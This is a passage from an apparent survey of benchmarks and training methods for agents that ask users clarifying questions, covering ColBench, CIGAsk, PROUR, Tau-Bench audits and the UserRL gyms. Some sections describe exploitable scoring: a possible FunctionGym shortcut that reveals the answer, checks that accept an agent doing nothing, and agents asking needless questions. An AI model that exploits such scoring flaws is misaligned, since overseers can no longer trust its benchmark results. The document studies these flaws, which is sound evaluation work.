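Asking questions made a large difference. GPT-4o succeeded on 16.2 percent of the coding tasks when it had to write the function immediately, and on 40.4 percent when it could talk to the user first. Llama-3.1-8B went from 6.9 to 22.4 percent. The reasoning model o1-mini reached only 30.3 percent with conversation, so strong reasoning did not guarantee good collaboration. The gains may be smaller with a real client, because the simulated user can look up every edge case in the reference code. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the product.

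The drawback is that the reward says little about individual questions. The function might fail because the agent never asked about an edge case or because it made an ordinary programming error, and the reward is 0 either way. SWEET-RL, the training method that Zhou and colleagues developed for ColBench, deals with this by training a second model, the critic, to judge each turn. The critic sees the reference code, and the agent doesn't. Training has three steps:

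1. Take pairs of recorded conversations about the same task in which one earned a higher reward than the other.
2. Train the critic so that its scores for the turns of the better conversation add up to more than its scores for the worse one. In symbols, it minimizes −log σ(βΣA⁺ − βΣA⁻), where A⁺ and A⁻ are the scores for turns in the better and worse conversation, β is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
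3. At each turn, have the agent write 16 possible messages and let the critic rank them. Then train the agent to prefer a message from the top half to one from the bottom half.

The critic's score for a message is how much more likely its tokens are, on average, under the critic than under the critic's original, untrained copy. A question about an edge case in the reference code can therefore get credit even though the agent could not have known the case was there.

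Zhou and colleagues used a critic that could see the reference code to train Llama-3.1-8B, which raised its score from 22.4 to 40.4 percent, level with GPT-4o. A method that compared whole conversations without a critic reached 34.4 percent. When they hid the reference code from the critic, the score fell to 31.2 percent, so the critic helped mainly because it could see the code. A year later, Kong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B from 15.3 to 43.9 percent on the same task, slightly above the 40.3 percent that GPT-4.1 scored without training on it.

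Scoring an agent's final product seems a better test of whether it asks useful questions than scoring the questions themselves, if a program can check the product. Unit tests can check code, but there is no such test for a request like "the best yoga class in my city", where comparing the agent's questions with a list of good ones may be the most one can do.

### When not to ask

Every task in IntentionGym calls for at least one question, and by default the environment does not penalize extra ones, so an agent trained on it could learn to ask every user questions. IN3 does include clear tasks, such as finding the average lifespan of a domestic cat, and the original experiments tested whether models could recognize them. GPT-4 judged 82 percent of the test tasks correctly, and a version of Mistral-7B trained for the purpose judged 85 percent correctly. However, 95 of the 108 test tasks are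 vague, so a model that called every task vague would have scored 88 percent.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained agents to make this choice, using a method called CIGAsk. Their main experiments use PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text in which each question has a label, ambiguous or clear. The agent can ask up to three clarifying questions before it answers. Besides a reward for a correct answer, it receives a bonus that depends on the label:

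| | Agent asks | Agent answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus for answering a clear question directly is deliberately set to zero, which affects how readily the agent should ask. If p is the probability that a question is ambiguous, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p), while answering directly earns −0.3p. Asking therefore earns a higher average bonus whenever p is above 1/3. If the agent got +0.3 for answering a clear question directly, the threshold would be 1/2.

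A separate reward measures how much the agent's question helps it reach the correct answer. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, within limits. If the reply raises the probability from 10 to 40 percent, the reward is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. In one example, the user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", the user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

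The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 PACIFIC questions. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
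| With the reward for useful replies | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the bonus for when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When the prompt let the model decide whether to ask for clarification, it asked more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Training reversed that, and most of the change came from the bonus. The trained model still asked for clarification on 26 percent of clear questions. Only 16 percent of the dataset is ambiguous, so if the test questions have the same mix, about six in ten of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. The same method worked much better with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3 percent of ambiguous questions and 3.1 percent of clear ones.

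The exact contribution of each reward is uncertain, because every figure comes from a single training run. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 lowered F1 to about 0.70, a bigger drop than removing either reward. The method also needs a label for every training question and a competent simulated user. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, F1 fell to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the small model's reply matched the user's intended meaning in only one.

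### Asking the user or checking the world

An agent that is missing information doesn't always need to ask the user, because it may be able to find the information itself. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 19,022 steps at which an agent was uncertain in customer-service conversations from Tau-Bench. GPT-5.5 labeled the steps, and the researchers corrected the labels by hand. In 89.1 percent of cases, the answer was in a customer profile, a tool, the company's rules or the conversation so far, while in the other 10.9 percent only the customer could supply it.

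If a customer wants to move to a later flight, for example, an agent that relies on asking the customer finds out what "later" means but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. An agent that relies on looking things up finds the reservation and the available flights, but books the wrong flight because it never asked what "later" meant.

The group's system, PROUR, decides between the two before each step. It makes five separate guesses at what the customer wants and estimates, for each guess, how likely the agent would be to take each possible next action. It then computes two quantities from the entropy H, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

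- Uncertainty about the user is H(average of the five distributions) − average of their five H values. It is high when different guesses call for different actions.
- Uncertainty about the world is the average of the five H values. It is high when the right action remains unclear even if one assumes a particular guess is correct.

If the five guesses are split between two flights but each guess leaves no doubt about which to book, all the uncertainty is about the user, and PROUR asks the user. If every guess leaves the same doubt about whether the fare can be changed, all the uncertainty is about the world, and PROUR checks the system. When both kinds of uncertainty are high, it asks first, since what to check may depend on the answer. When both are low, the agent acts without asking or checking. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model trained for the purpose, writes the questions to the user and the queries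 to the system.

The results below are for Qwen3-8B as the agent on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The average weights the two domains equally.

| Method | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Only checks the world | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Only asks the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

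Choosing between asking the user and checking worked best on average. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised success from 37.1 to 48.2 percent. Asking alone helped more than checking alone, which is surprising if nine in ten uncertainties concern the world. This is probably because every version of the agent can still make ordinary tool calls, so it already resolves many of those uncertainties without help. Missing preferences are rarer, but the agent can't look them up.

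The step counts exclude the model calls used to estimate uncertainty, about 30 before every step. When the researchers limited PROUR to 16 uncertainty estimates per conversation, the average time fell from 697 to 559 seconds and success rose slightly, to 29.4 percent.

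## Calling functions on a customer's behalf

PROUR's customer-service conversations and TauGym's tasks both come from Tau-Bench, a benchmark that the company Sierra launched in June 2024. In Tau-Bench, finding out what the customer wants is only part of the work. The agent also has to call functions that change the company's database, without breaking the company's rules. (FunctionGym, despite its name, involves no function calls.)

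### What a task contains

Tau-Bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each has four parts:

- **Database and tools.** The database holds customers, orders and reservations. The agent reads and changes it by calling functions such as `get_reservation_details`.
- **Policy.** The agent receives the company's rules in writing. In retail, for example, customers may exchange an item only for a different option of the same product.
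- **Customer.** A language model plays the customer from written instructions, which the agent never sees. They state what the customer wants and sometimes what they will settle for, such as a new ticket if changing the old one costs over $100.
- **Answer key.** This lists the changes a correct agent would make, plus any facts it has to tell the customer.

At each step, the agent either writes to the customer or calls one tool. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the state that following the answer key would have produced, and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes both checks as rule-based in the airline and retail domains. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. It therefore gets no partial credit for asking a good question or for completing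 two of three requested changes.

### One reservation, from request to score

In one airline task, a customer named Omar Rossi wants to change an existing reservation. He wants to be the passenger himself, fly in economy, bring three bags and pay any difference with a gift card. A successful conversation could go like this:

1. Omar says that he wants to change a reservation.
2. The agent asks which one, looks up reservation FQ8APE and checks what the policy allows.
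3. The agent asks what he wants to change and how he wants to pay.
4. The agent summarizes the changes, and Omar confirms them.
5. The agent makes three updates:

```
update_reservation_flights      economy, same-day flights HAT056 and HAT138, gift card
update_reservation_passengers   Omar Rossi
update_reservation_baggages     3 bags, 0 of them paid for
```

6. Omar ends the conversation, and the program compares the databases.

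If the agent charged Omar for a bag, used the wrong card, or never asked about bags, the databases would differ and the reward would be 0. If he had also wanted to know a price, the program would look for the figure in the agent's messages.

The details of this task come from an audit of Tau-Bench in *SABER*, by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025). *SABER* lists the task as faulty because its answer key gave only one order for the three updates, although the policy allows several. Comparing final states should make the order irrelevant, unless the database also records it.

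### Succeeding every time

A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every day. Tau-Bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, one runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the runs:

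pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in three of four runs, its pass^1 is 3/4. There are six ways to pick two runs, and three of them contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 1/2. Its pass^4 is 0 because one of the four runs failed.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. If one agent always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 75 percent. If another has a 75 percent chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent. The more common measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. For k = 8, it is still 75 percent for the first agent but nearly 100 percent for the second. That measure suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one, but not an airline's agent, because canceling a customer's flight takes effect on the first try.

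Future AGI's *Tau-Bench Explained* quotes the original results from mid-2024, in which agents such as GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks and scored below 25 percent on pass^8 in retail.

### The same tasks in TauGym

TauGym keeps the customers, databases and scoring, but the agent has to do everything through UserRL's single tool. Search can't reach the customer's records, since it returns only the list of functions or some general guidance. To look up a reservation, the agent has to choose Answer and write the function call as text inside the `content` field:

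```
Tau-Bench:  get_reservation_details(reservation_id="FQ8APE")

TauGym:     interact_with_env(
              choice="answer",
              content='{"name": "get_reservation_details",
                        "arguments": {"reservation_id": "FQ8APE"}}')
```

An untrained model could easily choose Search for this instead.

Qian and colleagues report the following scores on the 165 test tasks. The last column converts each score into a number of tasks.

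| Model | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 0.212 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.206 | 34 |
| Qwen3-4B, best trained version | 0.200 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.194 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.121 | 20 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 0.103 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.036 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.030 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.000 | 0 |

Training helped the small models a great deal, but the best of them solved only one more task than GPT-4o-mini did without any training.

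### Why the scores fell

Qian and colleagues give three possible reasons why models do so much worse in TauGym than on Tau-Bench. The Tau-Bench scores may partly reflect leaked test data or overfitting. Using a standardized tool correctly may be hard even for strong models. Models may also still lack user-centered skills, such as communicating clearly and adapting to the customer.

Leakage is a concern with Tau-Bench. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) replaced every policy value in the airline and retail domains so that agents could not recall them from training, and found much less memorization of newer domains. However, TauGym uses the same tasks and answers as Tau-Bench, so anything a model had memorized about them should also help it in TauGym. The model would lose only its familiarity with the original format, which is a problem with the interface.

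Poor communication skills can't explain the drop either. They would lower scores in both versions, because the customers want the same things in both.

The interface explanation fits the numbers much better. On the original interface, GPT-4o solved 62.6 percent of the retail tasks (72 tasks) and GPT-4o-mini solved 43.5 percent (50 tasks), according to a Princeton University leaderboard, *TAU-bench Retail*. In TauGym, they solved only 5 and 34 tasks, even though it adds the 50 airline tasks. The two sets of runs may differ in other ways, such as the model version, but those differences are unlikely to explain why GPT-4o solved 67 fewer tasks and the weaker model only 16 fewer. The complete failure of Qwen3-32B, when the smaller Qwen3-14B solved 17 tasks, also suggests a problem with the format.

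Two other features of the setup may have contributed. The UserRL experiments limited conversations to 16 turns, about half of TauGym's default of 30. Agents in the PROUR experiments needed more than 20 steps on average, so if those steps are comparable to turns, the limit would have cut many conversations short. The agent may also have lacked the policy document. The system prompt printed in the UserRL paper doesn't contain it, and every task in the gym shares that prompt even though the airline and the shop have different rules. The agent might have received the policy some other way, but without it the agent would have to guess what the company allows.

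One could separate these causes by running GPT-4o with ordinary function calls under the same turn limit, with and without the policy. Until someone does, a low TauGym score for an untrained model is weak evidence of how well it would serve a customer. The gains from training are also hard to interpret, because some of Qwen3-4B's improvement from 6 tasks to 33 probably came from just learning where to put a function call.

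### Wrong answer keys and weak checks

Cuadron and colleagues found that the original tasks also contain errors, which limited a perfect agent to about 70 percent in the airline domain and 92 percent in retail. For example, an agent that follows the policy fails two tasks because their answer keys violate it. In the retail task, the answer key exchanges an item for the identical item, which the policy forbids. In the airline task, it gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, which the policy allows only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation. This customer wants to do neither.

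Cuadron and colleagues also found that the instructions were too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. In some, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. Asking which card to use may not help, because the instructions given to the model playing the customer don't specify one.

The group corrected the tasks and released them as τ-Bench Verified. The results below are averages over three runs.

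| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 ranked last in the original airline domain and first in the corrected one. The errors therefore changed the ranking as well as the scores, and small score differences on the original airline tasks mean very little.

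Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as faulty. The Princeton group also offers the other 26 as a subset instead of repairing the faulty tasks, and the best agent on that subset's *Benchmark* page scores 83.1 percent.

Errors have turned up in later versions too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from τ²-Bench, Tau-Bench's 2025 successor, in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of their other flights. The agent made the right changes and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. It failed because the check looked for "1628", a total that includes the canceled reservations.

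Some checks have the opposite problem and accept bad work. *Veritas* (2026) tested the τ²-Bench checks on runs that should fail, including runs where the agent did nothing and near-misses that were almost right. On some tasks, doing nothing passed the check. On 33 others, the check rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught only 53 percent of a task's near-misses. Doing nothing can pass when the right response is to refuse. In the corrected version of the delayed-flight task, for example, a correct agent only looks things up, so an agent that did nothing would also leave the database in the right state.

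Careful review can catch many such errors before release. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers and has 580 tasks across ten domains. Manual review found that 101 of the tasks needed correction.

In March 2026, Sierra released a corrected version of the airline, retail and telecom tasks as part of τ³-Bench. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* credits Amazon's audit for many of the fixes and Anthropic for several others. The 2024 repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date, so a published score is hard to interpret without the task version.

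### How current models score

Frontier models now solve most of the older tasks. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* listed Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026, with 91.9 percent. That is almost exactly the ceiling Cuadron and colleagues found for the uncorrected retail tasks, so if the score comes from those tasks, there may be no room left to improve. In the telecom domain, which τ²-Bench added, the same model scores 99.3 percent and GPT-5.4 scores 98.9 percent, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

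The airline domain has more room for improvement. Claude Fable 5 ranks first on AI Router's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* with 80.2 percent, well above the 70 percent ceiling for the original tasks. Either the test used corrected tasks, or the model sometimes matched a wrong answer key. Stanford University's measurement database, Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, marks τ²-Bench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

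The banking domain, which Sierra introduced with τ³-Bench, was much harder at release. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. To resolve a disputed payment, it might have to freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. GPT-5.2 succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks. When Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, success rose only to 40 percent, so trouble finding documents accounted for less than half of the failures. GPT-5.2 is several generations old, and newer models probably do better.

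### Tools in the customer's hands

In Tau-Bench, only the agent can change anything. In real technical support, the customer often has to restart their phone or change a setting. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) models this in its telecom domain by giving the simulated customer tools as well. The domain is formally a decentralized POMDP, in which the agent and the customer act on the same world and each sees only part of it.

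Because the simulated customer has tools for checking and operating the phone, the agent has to find out facts that only the customer can check, as well as what the customer wants. It also has to explain each step clearly enough for the customer to carry it out. The tools make the simulation more reliable, because when the agent asks what the screen shows, the simulated customer can look instead of making something up.

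Barres and Dong also ran the tasks without a customer to separate mistakes in reasoning from mistakes in communication. Models did significantly worse when they had to guide someone else. This comparison isolates the effect of working through a user much better than the one between Tau-Bench and TauGym, where the interface changed.

A program generates the telecom tasks by combining small, checkable problems. This makes it easy to produce many tasks of controlled difficulty, but the problems may be more regular than those real customers bring. That could be one reason models now solve nearly all of the tasks.

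### Confirming a change or refusing it

*AppWorld-UL*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers more of the reasons an agent might need to talk to its user. Its 306 tasks take place in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. The researchers changed existing tasks so that the agent has to ask about something ambiguous, get confirmation before it acts, or tell the user that a request is impossible. The instructions for the simulated user limit what it knows, which should prevent it from inventing answers or giving away too much.

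GPT-5, released in 2025, succeeded on 117 of the AppWorld-UL tasks (38.2 percent), but scored around 80 percent on the corrected Tau-Bench tasks. This shows that a model can do well with one kind of conversation and still struggle with a mixture of kinds. The conversations can't account for the whole difference, though, because AppWorld-UL's apps are also more complex.

Cuadron and colleagues found evidence that asking for confirmation helps. They compared the number of database changes in each conversation with the number in a successful one. In Claude Sonnet 4's airline conversations, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 4 percent. An extra or missing lookup cut the odds by 19 percent. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since only changes affect the final database. Still, changes made up 14 to 18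 percent of all steps, so an agent could confirm each one with the customer without asking constantly.

Before each change, the SABER system has a second model describe the planned action in ordinary language and ask the customer to approve it. The system also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and removes old material from the conversation. On the corrected airline tasks, it raised Qwen3-235B's score from 58.5 to 78.2 percent and GPT-5's from 78.9 to 82.0 percent. In a separate comparison, confirmation and reminders helped about equally. But on the corrected retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell slightly, from 82.3 to 81.0 percent.

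These results assume a customer who reads each summary carefully. Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer, with the goal written in its instructions. A person who has already approved four changes may well approve the fifth without reading it.

### Customers on the phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns the airline, retail and telecom tasks into phone calls. The agents are *full-duplex*, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. The simulated caller may have an accent, call from a noisy street or interrupt. Simulated time runs separately from real time, so a slow but capable model can play the caller without causing pauses in the conversation.

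Sierra gives these success rates for agents on the same kinds of task:

| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Text, with reasoning | about 85% |
| Text, without reasoning | about 54% |
| Voice, clean audio | 31–51% |
| Voice, realistic audio and interruptions | 26–38% |

Voice agents' failures often begin when they ask who is calling. If an agent mishears one letter of a name or confirmation code, it can't find the customer's record, and everything after that fails. Text agents don't have this problem. Voice agents also lost track of requests with several parts.

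The voice simulator could have caused some of the failures by speaking unclearly or departing from its instructions. *τ-Voice* reports a qualitative analysis in which the agent's own behavior accounted for 79 to 90 percent of failures. The simulator's share is noticeable but too small to explain the gap between voice and text agents. In May 2026, Victor Barres, one of the benchmark's creators, wrote that in about eight months voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that don't use reasoning.

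### Building the agent from a client's wishes

All these environments come with the policy and tools already written. τ^τ-Bench, which Shi and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves out both and requires a coding agent, called the developer, to build a complete customer-service agent for a simulated business. The benchmark then tests the finished agent on simulated customers the developer has never seen.

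To create a task, the group breaks a company's policy into single facts, such as the amount of a fee, and spreads them across the kinds of records a business might keep: manuals, emails, spreadsheets, screenshots and recorded calls. In some tasks, it removes some facts from the records and gives them to a simulated client, so the developer can learn them only by asking. Because the removed facts are known, the program can also measure which ones the developer found out.

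The developer also has to stay within a budget for running the finished agent. The score is the agent's success rate minus the fraction by which its average cost per conversation exceeds the budget. An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time but runs 10 percent over budget scores 50 percent.

Shi and colleagues tested six setups on 53 tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, scored 23.9 percent. A reference agent written by experts scored 82.2 percent, so the tasks are largely solvable. Banking supplies 35 of the 53 tasks, so the average score depends heavily on one difficult domain.

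Developers communicated little with the client, even when one question would have revealed a missing requirement. They searched the records for keywords instead of reading them, and usually kept the first design that ran. They then tested it on cases they had written themselves, which couldn't reveal requirements they didn't know about.

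## Guessing hidden rules, entities and stories

Three of the UserRL gyms turn information gathering into a game. The agent has to find a rule in FunctionGym, an entity in TelepathyGym and the story behind a strange scene in TurtleGym. In all three, the agent can earn a reward only through the Answer operation, not by asking questions. A wrong answer carries no penalty by default, and the agent may try again until it succeeds or reaches the turn limit, which Qian and colleagues again set at 16.

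### Finding a rule from examples

FunctionGym, which uses no language model, works like the four-number puzzle that illustrated `reset()` and `step()`. The agent uses Action to try four numbers, Search to fetch the test case, and Answer to submit a result for it. An answer within 0.000001 of the correct value earns 1 and ends the episode, and any other answer earns 0.

Suppose the rule is to multiply the first two numbers, add the third and subtract the fourth:

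```
action  1, 1, 1, 1         -> 1             reward 0
action  2, 10, 100, 1000   -> -880          reward 0
action  3, 5, 7, 11        -> 11            reward 0
search                     -> 6, 4, 9, 2    reward 0
answer  31                 -> correct       reward 1
```

The first trial reveals little because the product, average and maximum of four ones are also 1. The second is much more informative because its inputs differ enough in size for the agent to see what happened to each: −880 is 20 + 100 − 1,000. The third trial confirms the rule.

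The paper mentions no safeguard in the gym against running the test numbers through Action, which would reveal the answer. The code may well have one, since the best trained model solved only 42 percent of the tasks and would probably have found this shortcut if it were available.

### Identifying what the user has in mind

TelepathyGym closely resembles Twenty Questions, which LMRL-Gym also included. The agent starts with a category, such as animals or landmarks. It uses Action to ask a yes/no question, and a language model given the entity replies "Yes", "No" or, if the question is ambiguous, "Maybe". Human players tended to add hints. The agent uses Answer to name an entity, and the model judges whether the guess is right. The correct entity or a clear synonym earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while a near miss earns 0.

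If the entity is the Golden Gate Bridge, a game could go like this:

| Turn | Operation | Content | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action | Is it in Europe? | No | 0 |
| 2 | Action | Did people build it? | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Action | Is it a bridge? | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | Answer | Sydney Harbour Bridge | Incorrect | 0 |
| 5 | Action | Is it in the United States? | Yes | 0 |
| 6 | Answer | Golden Gate Bridge | Correct | 1 |

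The guess on turn 4 ruled out only one bridge. The question on turn 5 ruled out every bridge outside the United States, so it would have been the better choice on turn 4.

### How much a question can reveal

Information theory measures the value of a reply in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. If the answer to a question is "Yes" for a fraction p of the candidates, the reply provides on average

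H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is never more than 1, and it reaches 1 when p is one half. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely landmarks, half of them in Europe and one in eight of them a bridge:

| First question | Left after "Yes" | Left after "No" | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in Europe? | 512 | 512 | 1 bit |
| Is it a bridge? | 128 | 896 | 0.54 bits |
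| Is it the Eiffel Tower? | 1 | 1,023 | 0.01 bits |

An agent can identify the landmark by asking ten questions that each split the remaining candidates evenly. If it instead named a different landmark on each of its 16 turns, it would find the right one in 1.6 percent of games.

With 16 turns, an agent can ask 15 questions and make one guess, so it can distinguish at most 2¹⁵, or 32,768, entities. Fourteen questions and two guesses cover the same number, but replacing more questions with guesses reduces that number. A "Maybe" could provide some extra information, but the simulated user is supposed to use it only for ambiguous questions.

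Mistakes by the simulated user matter more. If one reply in ten were wrong at random, each reply would provide at most 0.53 bits, so fifteen replies would provide about 8 bits, enough to separate only about 250 entities.

In practice, the candidates are not equally likely, because task writers probably favor famous ones. If one landmark task in eight were about the Eiffel Tower, asking about it immediately would yield 0.54 bits of information, as much as the bridge question above. The agent also needs to know enough about the candidates to use the replies. It gains little from learning that an animal has a four-chambered stomach if it doesn't know which animals have one.

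Kong and colleagues present a theorem on how much information an agent needs to succeed. To identify the right one of M equally likely possibilities with probability 1 − δ, the agent must gather at least log M − H(δ) − δ log(M − 1) bits. For 1,024 landmarks and 90 percent success, that is about 8.5 bits, so the agent needs at least nine yes/no replies.

This bound is correct for the total information that the replies give about the landmark, but the theorem applies it to a narrower quantity, which counts only how much each reply changes the agent's next action. The theorem fails as stated, because an agent could ask ten fixed questions and use the answers only when it guesses. The first nine replies would not change its next action, so this quantity would be 1 bit, even though the agent had learned 10 bits and would always guess correctly. A reply can therefore be essential even if it doesn't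 affect the agent's actions until much later in the conversation.

### Reconstructing a story

TurtleGym adapts "turtle soup", a game in which players work out the story behind a puzzling scene. The agent sees only the scene. It uses Action to ask a question or suggest what happened, and a language model given the full story replies "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". The agent uses Answer to submit a complete explanation.

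The model scores the explanation 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion in a list. The weighted scores add up to a total between 0 and 1, and a total of at least 0.9 ends the episode. The feedback includes what the agent got right but not what is wrong or missing.

The environment pays only for improvement on the best explanation so far. If a story has three criteria with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, four attempts could earn the following:

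| Attempt | Scores on the criteria | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The rewards add up to 0.90, the score of the best explanation, so the agent gains nothing by repeating itself.

*PRIME* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example from a system that stores written lessons from past conversations instead of changing the model's weights. In the puzzle "The Snowman's Secret", the narrator lost a sister who turned up in spring. The agent asked whether the sister was connected to a snowman (yes) and whether the snowman had a symbolic meaning (no), so it looked for a physical explanation. On turn 6 it answered that the sister's head was part of the snowman, which melted in spring, and earned the full score of 1.0. In another attempt, the agent decided too early that the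 secret was a coded message and scored 0.25.

Some puzzles also depend on knowledge that yes/no questions can hardly supply. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) shows one whose main character is a programmer. The solution relies on a common software industry expression that compares old, hard-to-maintain code to a pile of excrement. An agent could discover the character's job by asking, but it would probably get no further without knowing the expression.

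Yao and colleagues trained agents on these three gyms, which do not themselves penalize repeated requests to the user. They count each action that needs explicit user feedback, such as checking an answer, as a burden. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every such action reduced the burden, but it could also make agents worse at the task because they explored less. Their method instead penalizes two such actions in a row, which encourages the agent to gather evidence before asking the user to check again.

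### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *MIMESIS*. They trained a language model to behave more like a real user, then used it to train Qwen3-8B agents on the same five gyms as UserRL. They tested each agent with nine other simulated users, and the table gives the average over all nine. The ranges again cover the four UserRL training variants.

| Agent | Results from | FunctionGym | TelepathyGym | TurtleGym |
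|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | Qian and colleagues | 0.077 | 0.488 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | Qian and colleagues | 0.231–0.397 | 0.463–0.634 | 0.142–0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Qian and colleagues | 0.269–0.423 | 0.537–0.585 | 0.132–0.192 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | Qian and colleagues | 0.154 | 0.561 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | Qian and colleagues | 0.282 | 0.854 | 0.292 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qian and colleagues | 0.410 | 0.902 | 0.274 |
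| Qwen3-4B, untrained | Kong and colleagues | 0.026 | 0.488 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with InfoPO | Kong and colleagues | 0.115 | 0.542 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | Kong and colleagues | 0.051 | 0.732 | 0.267 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kong and colleagues | 0.423 | 0.829 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Phan and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.390 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3-8B, best training method overall | Phan and colleagues | 0.170 | 0.618 | 0.313 |

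In 2025, closed models stayed well ahead of the trained small models in the two games with yes/no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 37 of the 41 entities in TelepathyGym, while the best trained small model identified 26. In TurtleGym, GPT-4o scored 0.292 and the best trained model 0.192. In FunctionGym, however, the best Qwen3-8B model solved 33 of the 78 tasks, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

By October 2026, a trained Qwen3-8B had the highest TurtleGym score in the table, at 0.313, which is still low. No small model has nearly matched the closed models' scores in TelepathyGym. As with TravelGym, there are no results for the strongest models of late 2026.

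Comparisons between the papers are unreliable here too. GPT-4.1 solved only 4 FunctionGym tasks in one paper, while the older GPT-4o solved 22 in another, probably in large part because the setups differed.

The results from Phan and colleagues also suggest how much scores vary by chance. Code computes all the replies in FunctionGym, so changing the simulated user should make no difference. Yet one of their trained agents solved between 12 and 20 of the 78 tasks, depending on the user. Unless they altered the gym, that spread is noise, and small differences between training methods in a single game are weak evidence that one method is better.

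In TelepathyGym, agents' scores depend on which model simulates the user. All five agents tested got their lowest score, or tied for it, when Claude Opus 5 played the user. It may have judged guesses more strictly or answered questions differently.

### Attention to the user or general reasoning?

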